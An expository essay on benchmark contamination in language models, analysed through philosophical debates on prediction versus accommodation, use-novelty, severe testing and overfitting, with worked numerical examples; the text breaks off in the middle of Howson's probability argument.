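# Use-novelty and double-counting when AI models are trained on their own benchmarks

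## What does it mean for a test to have been used in building a model?

Developers measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and cite the scores as evidence that a system is good at something. Suppose that a language model correctly answers 90% of the 500 questions on a mathematics test, and that its developer cites this score when announcing the model. Suppose also that the developer trained the model on texts that included all 500 questions and their answers. The score is an accurate count of right answers, but it is much less clear what anyone can conclude from it, because the model may have learned to do mathematics or may have memorized the 450 answers it got right.

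In philosophy of science, double-counting means using the same data both to build a theory or model and to support it. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether a theory gains any support from data that its author already had, and climate scientists have had a similar dispute about models that they adjust to match past temperatures. With a neural network, it can be hard even to tell whether test data were used, because they can reach the network in several ways, some of which leave hardly any trace.

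### How developers build a language model

A neural network is a formula with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network text, mostly from the web. At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a program shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. In symbols, the program lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding text). Exam questions and published benchmarks also circulate on the web, so they can end up in the pretraining text without anyone intending it.

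Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several attempts at a task, a program or a second model gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the update makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. During training, the developer saves copies of the network, called checkpoints, compares them, and picks one for release. The released product also has settings outside the network, such as the standing instructions the model receives and how long it may reason before answering.

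Machine learning developers customarily divide data into three sets. They use training data to set the model's weights and validation data to choose between versions and settings. They use test data for neither, so that they can measure how the chosen version performs on new cases. The Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings that ran from 2006 to 2009, used secrecy to keep the validation and test data separate. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, Netflix held back about three million ratings, computed the running leaderboard from half of them and decided the winner on the other half. Everyday practice is less strict. The same chapter notes that textbooks advise keeping the test set in a "vault", yet developers often run tens of thousands of evaluations on popular test sets.

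### Routes from a test to a model

A test is used most directly when its exact items are in the training data, as in the opening case. The model is trained on both the question and the answer, which makes it more likely to give that answer to that question. A question leaked without its answer provides less information, only its wording and subject. Measurements of how much leaks raise scores vary.

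Paraphrases are harder to find because a filter that searches for matching text will miss them. They may be translations, forum discussions, or the same problem with different numbers. For example, a test might ask for the sum of the first 40 odd numbers (1,600), and a training text might work out the sum of the first 60 (3,600). The answers differ, but a model could learn from the text that the sum of the first *n* odd numbers is *n*², which would also solve the test problem. That rule is real mathematics, so nobody has a clear way to separate leaked variants of test questions from legitimate teaching material.

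Developers may also train the model on tasks of the same form as the test. The model then learns the test's format, its usual topics and level of difficulty, and how an answer must be written for the marking program to accept it, but not the answer to any test item.

Developers can also use a benchmark to select a model, by running several checkpoints or settings on it and keeping the best. This doesn't train the model on the questions, and it conveys little information about the test. A choice among 16 checkpoints gives at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, as much as the answers to two questions with four options each. But developers repeat the step. *Datasets* quotes a remark that researchers in a 1980s speech-recognition programme at first objected to two tests a year and ended up evaluating themselves every hour. The chapter also quotes a 1973 textbook by Richard Duda and Peter Hart, which already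 called long refinement of this kind "training on the testing data", though whether it spoils the test is a separate question.

A developer can also use the benchmark's metric as the reward in reinforcement learning. If the developer rewards the model on the test's own items, each pass-or-fail result conveys at most one bit, but a training run collects a great many results, and each update strengthens the attempts that passed. Correct answers can end up in the weights even though nobody supplied them as text. If the developer applies the same scoring rule to other items, the model gets no information about the test's particular questions but a great deal about the rule, including flaws such as a grader's bias toward long answers.

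Finally, a test can influence a model through the decisions of people who know the test. What they remember of it affects which kinds of text they collect, which skills they train and when they stop. This influence is diffuse and seldom written down, but researchers are aware of it. *Datasets* describes a custom in which a team with a record score in Chinese-to-English translation may point out that none of its members speaks Chinese, implying that they could not have fitted their method to the language even by accident. Few developers are that unfamiliar with a famous mathematics benchmark.

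### Prediction, accommodation and two kinds of novelty

Philosophers distinguish accommodation, a theory's fit with data that went into building it, from prediction, its fit with data that did not. Machine-learning researchers call every output of a network a prediction, including its output on an item it has been trained on a hundred times. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) starts from the philosopher Roger White's 2003 version of the distinction. Because White framed it for theories, the paper first adapts it to trained models, then asks which of their outputs count as accommodation and which as prediction.

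*State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus 2013) gives an example that shows why the distinction might matter. One scientist derives a prediction from her theory, tests it and succeeds. Another collects evidence and alters her theory to fit. A third secretly gathers evidence, fits her theory to it, and then announces as a prediction that the same evidence will turn up, which it does. Most people feel that the third has cheated. But if accommodated evidence supports a theory as well as predicted evidence does, she lied only about something incidental. Predictivism is the view that predicted evidence supports a theory more. The developer in the opening case closely resembles the third scientist if the announcement leaves out the leak, and the second if the leak is mentioned.

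On the older view, evidence counts as predicted only if it was unknown when the theorist built the theory, which is called temporal novelty. Since the 1970s most of the debate has been about use-novelty, which allows the evidence to be old as long as the theorist did not use it in building the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives the main reason for the change, which is that temporal novelty makes the support for a theory depend implausibly on when somebody learned a fact.

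The standard example is the motion of Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun. The perihelion slowly shifts around the Sun, and the pull of the other planets does not account for all of the shift. Le Verrier found this discrepancy more than half a century before Einstein explained it. According to *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021), the discrepancy was 45 seconds of arc per century, give or take 5, and on 18 November 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity supplies 43. His formula for the advance in one revolution is 3π*A*/[*a*(1 − *e*²)], where *A* depends on the strength of gravity and the mass of the Sun, *a* is half the long axis of the orbit and *e* measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. All of these quantities can be found without using the discrepancy, and the formula has no free parameter that Einstein could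 have adjusted to get 43. On the usual account, the evidence was therefore use-novel even though it was old.

The example simplifies the history. Einstein had hoped as early as 1907 that a new theory of gravitation would explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso worked out what an earlier draft of the theory predicted. Its formula had a factor of 1.25π where the final theory has 3π, so it gave only 18 seconds of arc per century. Einstein kept quiet about the result and worked on the draft for two more years, but in a letter of November 1915 he listed the 18 seconds among his reasons for dropping it. Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, argues that the failure mattered to him mainly because he linked it to another one, the draft's inability to handle rotation. On either account, Mercury's orbit supplied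 no number in the final formula, but it may have helped to rule out an earlier candidate, much as a low benchmark score can lead a developer to discard a checkpoint.

The episode also shows how hard use-novelty is to establish. *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript*, from the Einstein Papers Project, notes that after the 1907 letter Einstein did not mention the anomaly in his publications or surviving letters until late 1915. A reader of that record alone might have concluded that he had put Mercury aside. Only the scratch calculations, which reached the editors of his papers in the late 1980s, revealed the work of 1913. Douglas and Magnus argue more generally that one can usually tell whether a fact was known at a given date, but that it is much harder to tell whether a scientist used it.

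Some philosophers reject use-novelty, arguing that a theorist's hopes and intentions have no bearing on how well the evidence supports the theory. This objection is somewhat weaker for neural networks, because whether a question was in the training data doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, and the developer can in principle check the files. It still applies to design decisions, where the only record may be in people's heads. Even an exam written after training ended may reuse old problems, so its date doesn't guarantee that its questions were absent from the training data.

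The dispute over whether prediction counts for more predates these refinements. William Whewell held that a successful prediction of unknown facts confirms a theory more than any explanation of known ones. Such success, in a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell*, is "nothing strange, if the theory be true, but quite unaccountable, if it be not". He valued success even more when the facts differed in kind from those that had suggested the theory. John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar". Coko (2023), in *Hypothesis and Consilience in the Nineteenth Century*, reconstructs Mill's argument. Whewell had compared a theory to the key of a coded inscription, which is shown to be right when it correctly deciphers a part not yet seen. Mill answered that a wrong key which fits all the visible letters may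 well fit the few that remain, for instance if the author designed the inscription to have two readings. Mill's point is sound for a key because a key applies one rule to every letter. A model that has stored its answers one by one can fit every question it has seen and still fail on the next, so the point does not carry over to it.

### What the score is supposed to support

Here, evidence *e* confirms a hypothesis *h* when it raises the probability of *h*: p(*h* | *e*) > p(*h*). The increase may be slight, and *h* may still be improbable.

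Let *h* be the claim that the model can solve fresh problems of the test's type, and suppose, using invented numbers, that *h* has a probability of 30% before the test. If the questions were not in the training data, a model with the ability might have a 0.8 probability of reaching 90%, and a model without it a 0.05 probability. A score of 90% then raises the probability of *h* from 30% to about 87%. If the questions and answers had leaked, the two probabilities might instead be 0.95 and 0.85, and the same score would raise the probability of *h* only to about 32%. The score still confirms *h*, but so slightly that a reader who took the 90% at face value would be badly misled.

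This method has a known problem with old evidence. Once a scientist is certain of *e*, its probability is 1, and conditioning on it changes nothing. Weinstein applies this to Mercury, where a fact Einstein had known for years could give his theory no support, a consequence the philosopher Clark Glymour had called absurd. The figures above use a common fix, due to Colin Howson, which is to take the probability *e* would have had for someone who did not yet know it. The problem arises with any known evidence, whether or not anyone used it to build the theory, so it is not by itself a reason to distrust a leaked test.

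The calculation also depends on which hypothesis *h* stands for, and developers often don't say. One hypothesis is that the model answers 90% of these 500 questions correctly, which the score establishes whether or not the questions leaked. Another is that the model would do as well on new questions from the same source, and a leak most directly weakens the evidence for this one. A stronger hypothesis is that the model can be trusted with an engineer's calculations. Even a clean score supports that only in part, because an engineer's problems differ from exam questions. A developer may also mean that the training method is a good one, which is a claim about models not yet built.

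This last separation has a counterpart in philosophy. John Worrall argues, in Douglas and Magnus's summary, that accommodated evidence doesn't support a general theory, and that it supports a particular version of the theory only for scientists who already accept the general one. In a network, the general theory is the architecture with its weights still open, and the particular version is that architecture with its trained weights. If Worrall is right, a score on leaked questions is no evidence that such a network can learn mathematics at all, but a developer who has other grounds for thinking it can may learn something about the trained weights from the score.

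## Can evidence used to build a theory ever support it?

The strictest answer is no. According to the null support thesis, data cannot support a theory that was built to fit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on prediction lists Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos among those who held this thesis, although they denied that even successful predictions confirm a theory. Ronald Giere, who thought that successful predictions do confirm theories, gave the thesis its best-known argument in 1984. If a scientist uses known facts to construct a model, he wrote, those facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis even if it were wildly mistaken". The model's fit to those facts therefore seems to give the hypothesis no support.

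The philosopher Deborah Mayo (1996) opens *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* with the February 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center in New York. Within a day, nineteen callers had claimed responsibility, but they all called after the first news reports, which greatly weakened their credibility. Less than a week later, investigators found an identification number on a mangled piece of a truck's chassis and used it to trace the man who had rented the truck. Both the callers and the investigators fitted a claim about the culprit to facts they already had, but only the investigators had good evidence for theirs.

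Colin Howson objected to Giere's talk of chances. He argued that a hypothesis has a definite content, and a given fact either contradicts it or doesn't. He attributed chances to the experiment instead, since it might have come out differently. Mayo reads Giere more charitably, as making a point about how scientists build hypotheses. If the data had been different, the scientist would have built a different hypothesis that fitted those data too.

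Even on the charitable reading, the thesis has counterexamples. In one from Howson, an urn holds black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ticket *k* times, noting its colour and putting it back each time, and gets black *r* times. She then proposes that the share of black tickets in the urn is *r*/*k*, give or take a margin ε. Suppose 620 of 1,000 draws are black. The usual formula, ε = 2√[(*r*/*k*)(1 − *r*/*k*)/*k*], gives a margin of about 0.03, so her hypothesis is that between 59% and 65% of the tickets are black. She got this hypothesis from the draws, but they are also very good evidence for it, because intervals computed in this way contain the true share about 95 times in 100. She does rely on a background theory that each draw is independent of the others and has the same probability of being black. If somebody had been changing the tickets between draws,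 the 620 black draws would be much weaker evidence for her hypothesis.

Mayo's own counterexample is simpler. She adds up her students' scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, and divides by the number of students. Suppose the average is 1121. She constructed the claim that the class average is 1121 entirely from the scores, and the same scores prove it without a check on a second set of students.

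Mayo concludes that Giere's argument confuses two claims. Saying that a hypothesis built to fit the data will fit them "no matter what" can mean that it will fit whatever the data are, or that it will fit whether or not it is true. Only the second would undermine the data's support for the hypothesis. In the case of the class average, the first claim holds because any set of scores has an average that fits it, but the second fails because, barring an arithmetic error, the scores cannot yield a false average. Mayo imagines the same confusion in a courtroom. The prosecutor says that only the suspect's guilt explains how well the evidence fits him, and the defence replies that the investigators built their hypothesis to account for the evidence. This reply explains how the investigators arrived at a hypothesis that fits, but leaves open whether it would have fitted an innocent man.

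When a benchmark has leaked into a model's training data, a 90% score still shows that the model answers 90% of those particular questions correctly, just as students' scores establish their class average. But the score doesn't establish that the model can solve fresh problems.

### Severe tests

Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, turns the distinction into a criterion. A hypothesis *H* passes a severe test with data *x* if *x* fits *H*, and if the test would very probably have produced a worse fit had *H* been false. As a number:

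severity = 1 − P(a fit at least this good; *H* is false).

The semicolon means "calculated on the assumption that". The formula needs no prior probability for *H*, and the result is not the probability that *H* is true. If a scientist used *x* to construct *H*, the calculation must include the rule she used to get from *x* to *H*. The rule for the urn produces a false interval about 5% of the time, so the estimate passes with a severity of about 0.95.

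With the invented figures given earlier for the mathematics test, the severity is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 on unseen questions and 1 − 0.85 = 0.15 on leaked ones.

The criterion also rules out some hypotheses that look well supported. The statistician Leslie Kish described a study that compared many features of infant training, such as nursing, weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting and adjustment to school. It found a number of high correlations, but with so many pairs, some were likely to appear by chance. Mayo works through a simplified version in which a researcher compares breast-fed and bottle-fed children on 20 traits. Each comparison has a 5% chance of seeming to show a difference where there is none. She finds one apparent difference, in psychological problems, and reports only that. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, the probability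 of finding at least one apparent difference would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. The reported difference has therefore passed a test with a severity of only 0.36. The severity would have been 0.95 if she had picked that trait in advance and tested nothing else. The difference may still be real, but this search is poor evidence for it.

Evidence found by searching can still support a hypothesis. Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, recalls how she found the driver who had dented her parked Camaro. She looked among the cars near the scene for a tail fin that matched the dent, and the police made the driver back into her car again. The fin fitted perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. Someone can search through many innocent cars without finding such a match, but a search through 20 unrelated traits will find a correlation more often than not.

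Scientists also use data to explain away results that contradict a theory. Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that a body that broke away from Jupiter had repeatedly passed close to the Earth, causing catastrophes that ancient peoples recorded. When a culture's records didn't mention the catastrophes, he said that it had suffered collective amnesia. He could say this of any such culture, whether or not it had forgotten anything, so his explanation was tested with minimal severity. But some explanations of this kind are sound. In 1919 astronomers photographed an eclipse to test Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight by 1.75 seconds of arc. One set of plates, from Sobral in Brazil, seemed to contradict him, and the astronomers concluded that the Sun's heat had distorted a mirror. Mayo counts their explanation as severely tested, because known methods of analysing the plates could show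 whether the mirror had expanded unevenly.

Hudson disputed the example in 2003, arguing that there were good historical reasons to doubt that the plates were unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives Mayo's answer that the plates were at least suspect, so the physicists were right to discard them. If Hudson is right about the history, the example fails without undermining the criterion, because the mirror explanation would then count as poorly tested under it.

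### What the data support, and on what condition

Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, also rejects the null support thesis as it stands, but he keeps part of it. His main example comes from nineteenth-century optics. A physicist already accepts that light consists of waves and wants to know the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp, which the general theory leaves open. She shines the light through two narrow slits, a distance *d* apart, onto a screen at a distance *D*. Bright and dark fringes appear, and she measures the distance *X* from the central fringe to the next. The wave theory implies that the wavelength is

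λ = *dX*/√(*X*² + *D*²).

If the slits are half a millimetre apart and the screen is a metre away, an *X* of 1.18 millimetres gives a wavelength of about 0.00059 millimetres. Anyone who accepts the wave theory now has nearly conclusive evidence for the more specific theory that sodium light has this wavelength, but someone who doubts the wave theory has no new reason to believe it, because a different *X* would have led to a different λ.

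This is conditional confirmation, meaning that the fringes support the specific theory only if the general one has independent support. Confirmation becomes unconditional when the specific theory, with its wavelength already fixed, correctly implies the result of another experiment, such as one with a single slit. That result supports both the specific theory and the general one.

The condition matters because people can build bad theories from data in the same way. Worrall describes a creationist who believes that God made the world in 4004 BC. To account for fossils, she adds that God included bone-like objects and pretty patterns in the rocks. Given her general belief, the fossils are nearly conclusive evidence for this version of it, and her deduction has the same form as the physicist's. But the physicist had other evidence for the wave theory, while the fossils are no evidence for creationism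 itself.

Howson's urn fits the same pattern. Given a background theory about how the draws work, the draws support the estimate of the share of black tickets, but they don't by themselves support that theory. The example refutes the claim that data used to build a theory support nothing, but it does not show that they support everything the scientist assumed.

Alan Musgrave had raised a different problem in 1974. Two scientists might reach the same theory by different routes, one using a certain fact and the other not. If support depended on the route, the fact would support the theory when one scientist proposed it but not when the other did. Worrall agrees that this would be absurd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he answers that support depends on whether the theory's construction needed the fact, not on whether the scientist happened to use it.

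Astronomers before Copernicus, for example, knew that planets sometimes appear to reverse direction. If the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun, we will see a reversal whenever the Earth overtakes another planet or another planet overtakes it, with no adjustment to the theory. Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, needed extra circles, called epicycles, to produce the reversals. The reversals therefore support Copernicus unconditionally and Ptolemy only conditionally, whatever either man had in mind. For sodium light, by contrast, every physicist needs some measurement, because the general theory does not fix the wavelength. Worrall is a predictivist in the weak sense, because he takes support to be a logical relation between theory and data, and treats the history of how the scientist used the data only as a clue to that relation.

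The "needed" reading suggests that we should ask whether a language model would have acquired the same ability without the leaked questions. A developer could in principle find out by training the model again without them. If the retrained model had the same ability, the leaked questions would have been used in the original training but not needed.

Worrall's claim that fitted data never support the general theory may be too strong. *Introduction* (Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz, 2014) describes an amendment by Schurz, who limits the claim to general theories that could have fitted every possible outcome of the experiment. For example, the theory that two quantities are related by a straight line has two free parameters, the slope and the height. Some line will fit any two points, so two points don't support the theory. But no line fits most sets of ten points, so if ten measured points do lie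 on a line, they support the theory, even though the scientist used all ten to fix the slope and the height. Worrall's claim still applies to a leaked benchmark under Schurz's limit, because a large network could have memorized 500 wrong answers as easily as 500 right ones.

### Where Mayo and Worrall disagree

They agree about the class average, though Worrall finds it odd to call the average a hypothesis when the scores determine it. He has a point, since a claim that only restates its data is a poor analogy for theories that go beyond their data. The urn is the better counterexample, because the estimate covers tickets nobody has drawn.

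Mayo and Worrall's larger disagreement is about what makes double use acceptable. Mayo takes Worrall to think that a test can be severe only if the data are use-novel. She denies this, and also denies that use-novelty is enough, since a test with new data can still be too easy. Worrall requires independent support for the general theory, and Mayo replies that this support has to consist of severe tests. She points out that the astronomers of 1919 established that a mirror had warped without the strong evidence for general relativity that came decades later. She also judges bad attempts to rescue a theory more harshly than he does. Worrall allows that a creationist can have conditional support for her own version of creationism, but on Mayo's account Velikovsky's amnesia hypothesis fails even as a claim about one particular culture, because he did nothing that could have shown it to be false.

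Giere and Worrall also disagree about Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light. In the early nineteenth century, the theory accounted for a known fact, the fringes that light forms at the shadow of a straight edge. Giere says that Fresnel used this fact, because he would not have put forward a theory that failed to account for it. Worrall counts the same fact as use-novel. Mayo thinks the prize committee that judged Fresnel's work did not need to settle whether he had used it. Of Fresnel's 125 measurements, 115 were within a hundredth of a millimetre of his theory's values, and the worst was off by five hundredths. If the theory had been badly wrong about diffraction, such close agreement would have been very improbable, however Fresnel had arrived at the theory.

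Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argued in 2004 that Mayo gets her verdicts by switching between two notions of severity. In their example, Marsha measures her desk with a tape and concludes that it is 150 centimetres wide, give or take one. On what they call the rigid reading, one keeps this hypothesis fixed and works out how likely the data would be to fit it this well if it were false. That is unlikely, so Marsha's test is severe, as it should be. But the researcher who searched 20 traits also passes, because the one difference she reported had only a 5% chance of appearing if it wasn't real. On the non-rigid reading, one considers whatever hypothesis the procedure would have produced. The researcher now fails, as she should, but so does Marsha, because she would have announced a width that fitted her tape however wide the desk was.

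Mayo calls this a false dilemma. She replies that the relevant probability is that the procedure will produce a hypothesis that is itself false. If the desk had been 200 centimetres wide, Marsha would have reported about 200, as a measurement should. But the search through 20 traits produces a false claim 64% of the time when there are no real differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes her reply as allowing two versions of the definition that express a single conception. In the paper itself, she insists that the criterion stays the same and only its application changes.

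Her reply answers the charge, because the same calculation distinguishes the desk from the search. But it also brings back Musgrave's problem. Suppose one researcher tests only for psychological problems, while another tests 20 traits and reports only the result for psychological problems. Their data on that trait could be identical, yet Mayo would give their conclusions severities of 0.95 and 0.36. She accepts this because she holds that the warrant for a hypothesis depends on the rule that actually produced it. Worrall's "needed" reading avoids the problem, but it offers no obvious way to give less support to the conclusion of the second researcher, who adjusted no parameter and only chose what to report.

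Mayo's approach therefore requires a record of the procedure. She grants in her 2014 paper that deciding which description of a procedure is relevant can take some work, and that in many cases, even fully statistical ones, there is no general way to calculate how double use changes the error probabilities. Someone who sees only a language model's final score has no record of the procedure and no calculation of how double use changed those probabilities.

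## Why might successful prediction still count for more?

Strong predictivists hold that predicted evidence is better in itself, while weak predictivists hold that a successful prediction is a sign of something else that makes a theory more credible. On the weak view, the prediction adds little for someone who has already checked that other feature directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also separates global predictivists, who think that prediction is always superior, from local ones, who think so only in certain cases. The null support thesis is a strong and global form of predictivism.

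Strong predictivism has few defenders. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, objects that it makes the origin of a hypothesis matter in a way that no current theory of justification can explain. Weak predictivism is much easier to accept, and the philosopher Roger White has called it "not controversial". Its supporters disagree about what successful prediction is a sign of, and the answer determines when we can ignore whether a result was predicted.

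### A hundred coin tosses

*Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) presents a thought experiment in which someone tosses a normal-looking coin 99 times and the results look random. A subject who has written down the results reads them back and predicts that the hundredth toss will be heads. In another version, the subject predicts all 100 tosses before the first one. His first 99 predictions are correct, and he has predicted heads for the hundredth.

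Both subjects state the same 100 results, and the same 99 observations support them. But the people Maher asked gave the reader's prediction of the hundredth toss a probability of about 1/2 of being right, and the caller's a probability near 1. They reasoned that the reader was probably guessing, while the caller must have some reliable way of predicting tosses.

Suppose that before the experiment we give a subject one chance in a trillion of having a perfect method for predicting coin tosses. Someone with such a method always calls 99 tosses correctly, while someone without one does so with a probability of (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. After 99 correct predictions, the odds that the subject has a method are therefore about 10⁻¹² to 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰, or 600,000 trillion to one in favour. A subject who instead reads the 99 results from a list will get them all right with or without a method,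 so the chance that he has one stays at one in a trillion.

Maher proves a more general result. He assumes for simplicity that a method is either perfect or no better than chance. Let *r* be the probability that it is perfect, given the evidence so far, and let δ be the probability that the hypothesis is true if the method is no better than chance. Then

P(hypothesis) = *r* + δ(1 − *r*).

For the coin, δ is 1/2. The caller's *r* is almost 1, so his list of 100 results is almost certainly right, while the reader's *r* is almost 0, so his list has a probability of about 1/2. Prediction makes a difference only by raising *r*. If we already knew that the method was perfect or worthless, the caller's success could not change *r*, so it would not matter whether he had called the tosses or read them back.

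Maher thinks that chemists reasoned like this about Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table. They had little faith in looking for patterns among the elements. When John Newlands presented one in 1866, someone asked whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order. Mendeleev's 1871 table covered 62 elements and had gaps, and he described in detail three undiscovered elements that would fill them. Chemists then found gallium and scandium, which matched two of his descriptions, and became much more confident that the third element existed. Maher argues that their confidence grew because a method they had thought worthless had succeeded twice, and that going from 62 known cases to 64 cannot explain the change. But Douglas and Magnus find it unclear how far the predictions persuaded chemists, since the table also made sense of many facts they already knew.

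### When the evidence has an obvious pattern

In 2001 Marc Lange changed the coin case so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, and both subjects predict that the hundredth will alternate too. The difference between the subjects almost disappears, because anyone who has seen 99 alternating tosses has good reason to expect the pattern to continue. In Maher's formula, δ is close to 1, so *r* hardly matters.

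The formula can therefore account for Lange's case, but Lange explains the difference between the subjects in another way. He uses Nelson Goodman's idea of an arbitrary conjunction, a claim whose parts give each other no support. "The Sun contains helium and 17 is a prime number" is one, since we learn nothing about 17 by checking the Sun. A random-looking list of 99 tosses with a guess at the end appears to be another. When someone correctly predicts the whole list, we start to suspect that something we haven't noticed connects the tosses. With the alternating tosses, we can see a connection for ourselves. Lange therefore takes successful prediction as a sign that the parts of a theory support each other.

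Lange suggests that scientists who accommodate evidence tend to produce arbitrary conjunctions. One of his examples is Hendrik Lorentz's hypothesis that objects contract as they move through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Lorentz added it to his theory of electrodynamics because optical experiments had failed to detect any motion through the ether. On Lange's reading, evidence for either the contraction or the electrodynamics did not support the other. A neural network that has merely memorized the answers to a mathematics test has the same defect.

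Worrall replied to both of them. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* he argues that Maher has found no scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence counts, and that Maher's view is best seen as a less well formulated version of Worrall's own. He has a point about the order, because Maher's proof depends on whether the method received the 99 results as input, and would work equally well for old results that the method had never received.

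### Fudging and good aim

Peter Lipton's explanation is that scientists who already know a result may distort a theory to fit it, which he calls fudging. Some eighteenth-century chemists, for example, believed that burning substances release a material called phlogiston. When some substances were found to gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. This accounted for the measurements but clashed with their other beliefs about matter. A scientist who doesn't yet know the result of an experiment can't fudge her theory to fit it, because she doesn't know what changes that would require.

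We can sometimes spot a fudge by examining the theory itself. Negative weight, for example, is odd whether or not we know why somebody proposed it. But Lipton argues that scientists are imperfect judges of how coherent a theory is, and that someone who has worked hard to fit a result may find her solution natural when her colleagues do not. Knowing that she accommodated the result therefore gives us a reason to suspect the theory even when we can't find anything wrong with it.

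White begins with a flaw in a popular argument for predictivism. According to that argument, if a scientist built a theory to fit a fact, her work explains the fit, and if she did not, only the theory's truth can explain it. But whether a theory implies a fact is a matter of logic, which neither the theory's truth nor the scientist's intentions can explain. White therefore asks why the scientist chose a theory that implies the fact. She may have designed it to do so, or her way of choosing theories may be reliably aimed at the truth.

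He compares the scientist to an archer. If an archer hits a small target, we have reason to think her aim is good and to expect her to hit others. We have no such reason if she shot first and then painted the target around the arrow. Similarly, a theory's fit with certain facts is evidence that the scientist is good at finding true theories, unless she built those facts into the theory.

White presents this as a strong form of predictivism because he thinks prediction would keep some of its advantage even for an observer who had all the relevant evidence and background knowledge. This observer still could not be certain how reliable the scientist's instruments and principles of reasoning were, so the scientist's success would still be informative. White is probably right about this, but "strong" is a confusing label, because prediction is still a sign of something else, reliable aim, which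 even a very well-informed observer cannot check completely.

### Overfitting and the Akaike score

*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) gives the explanation that is easiest to put into numbers. Measurements contain errors, so even a true theory will almost never fit them perfectly. A theory that fits them too well is overfitted, meaning it has adapted to errors that will be different next time.

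Their two scientists are called Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny sees part of a set of data, proposes a theory and accurately predicts the rest. Annie sees all the data and proposes a theory that fits them. Should we expect Penny's theory to be more accurate than Annie's in future?

Hitchcock and Sober answer with a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. A model here is a family of curves, such as all straight lines, and fixing its adjustable parameters picks out one curve. Akaike's estimate of how accurately a model will predict new data is

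score = log P(data; best-fitting curve) − *k*,

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. The logarithm rewards close fit, and subtracting *k* penalizes flexibility.

Suppose there are ten points, and each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If *S* is the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and a curve, the natural logarithm of the probability is −9.19 − *S*/2. With invented values of *S*, the scores are:

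| Model | *k* | *S* | Log-likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 8 | −13.19 | −15.19 |
| Parabola | 3 | 7 | −12.69 | −15.69 |
| Ninth-degree polynomial | 10 | 0 | −9.19 | −19.19 |

The polynomial passes through every point and still has the worst score. The parabola fits slightly better than the line, but its third parameter raises the log-likelihood by only 0.5, which is less than the penalty of 1 for adding it.

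In this example, if the true relation is a straight line, a fitted curve with *k* parameters has an average *S* of 10 − *k* on the ten points used to fit it and 10 + *k* on ten new measurements taken at the same positions. The original points therefore make the model look better than it will be on new ones by an average of 2*k*. The log-likelihood contains *S*/2, so the penalty that corrects for this difference is *k*.

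Now suppose that Penny saw six of the points and predicted the other four, while Annie saw all ten. If both proposed a straight line, Penny's successful predictions give us no reason to prefer her theory. If anything, Annie's line will be slightly more accurate on average, because she fitted it to more points. If Penny proposed the line and Annie the polynomial, the line scores better, but it would also have scored better if Annie had proposed it. Once we can see both models and score them on the same data, we don't need to know who predicted what.

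But suppose we haven't seen either theory and know only that Penny predicted four points and Annie accommodated them. We can't calculate a score for either theory. Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit her first six points, because an overfitted curve usually does badly on new ones. We have no such evidence about Annie. Hitchcock and Sober conclude that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Their predictivism is weak and local, and they take no position on how often scientists are in each situation.

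Douglas and Magnus object that the argument covers only the step from noisy measurements to a pattern, such as a curve or the width of a desk, and not the step from patterns to a theory that explains them. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that the basic commitments of a theory can act as adjustable parameters too, but it is far from obvious how to count them.

A neural network's adjustable parameters are its weights, which are easy to count. But subtracting their number doesn't give a usable score, because Akaike's result assumes many more data points than parameters. A large network may have more weights than training examples and still perform well on new cases. Developers instead test the network on data they kept out of training, as Penny did with her last four points.

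### Is the advantage an illusion?

John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1921 that the special virtue of prediction is "altogether imaginary". He thought that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason to believe it. If the data then agree with the hypothesis, it has two sources of support, whereas a hypothesis made up to fit the data has only the data. Keynes added that if the hypothesis was just a guess, proposing it first adds no support.

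Howson made a similar argument with probabilities. Suppose theory A implies a certain fact, and theory B has a free parameter that its supporters set using the fact. In an invented example, each theory has a probability of 20% before anyone learns the fact. B's parameter has ten equally probable values, and only one fits, so B with that value starts at 2%. The fact itself has a prior probability of 25%. A and the fitted version of B both imply the fact, so learning it divides their probabilities by 0.25. A rises from 20% to 80%, and the fitted version of B from 2% to 8%.

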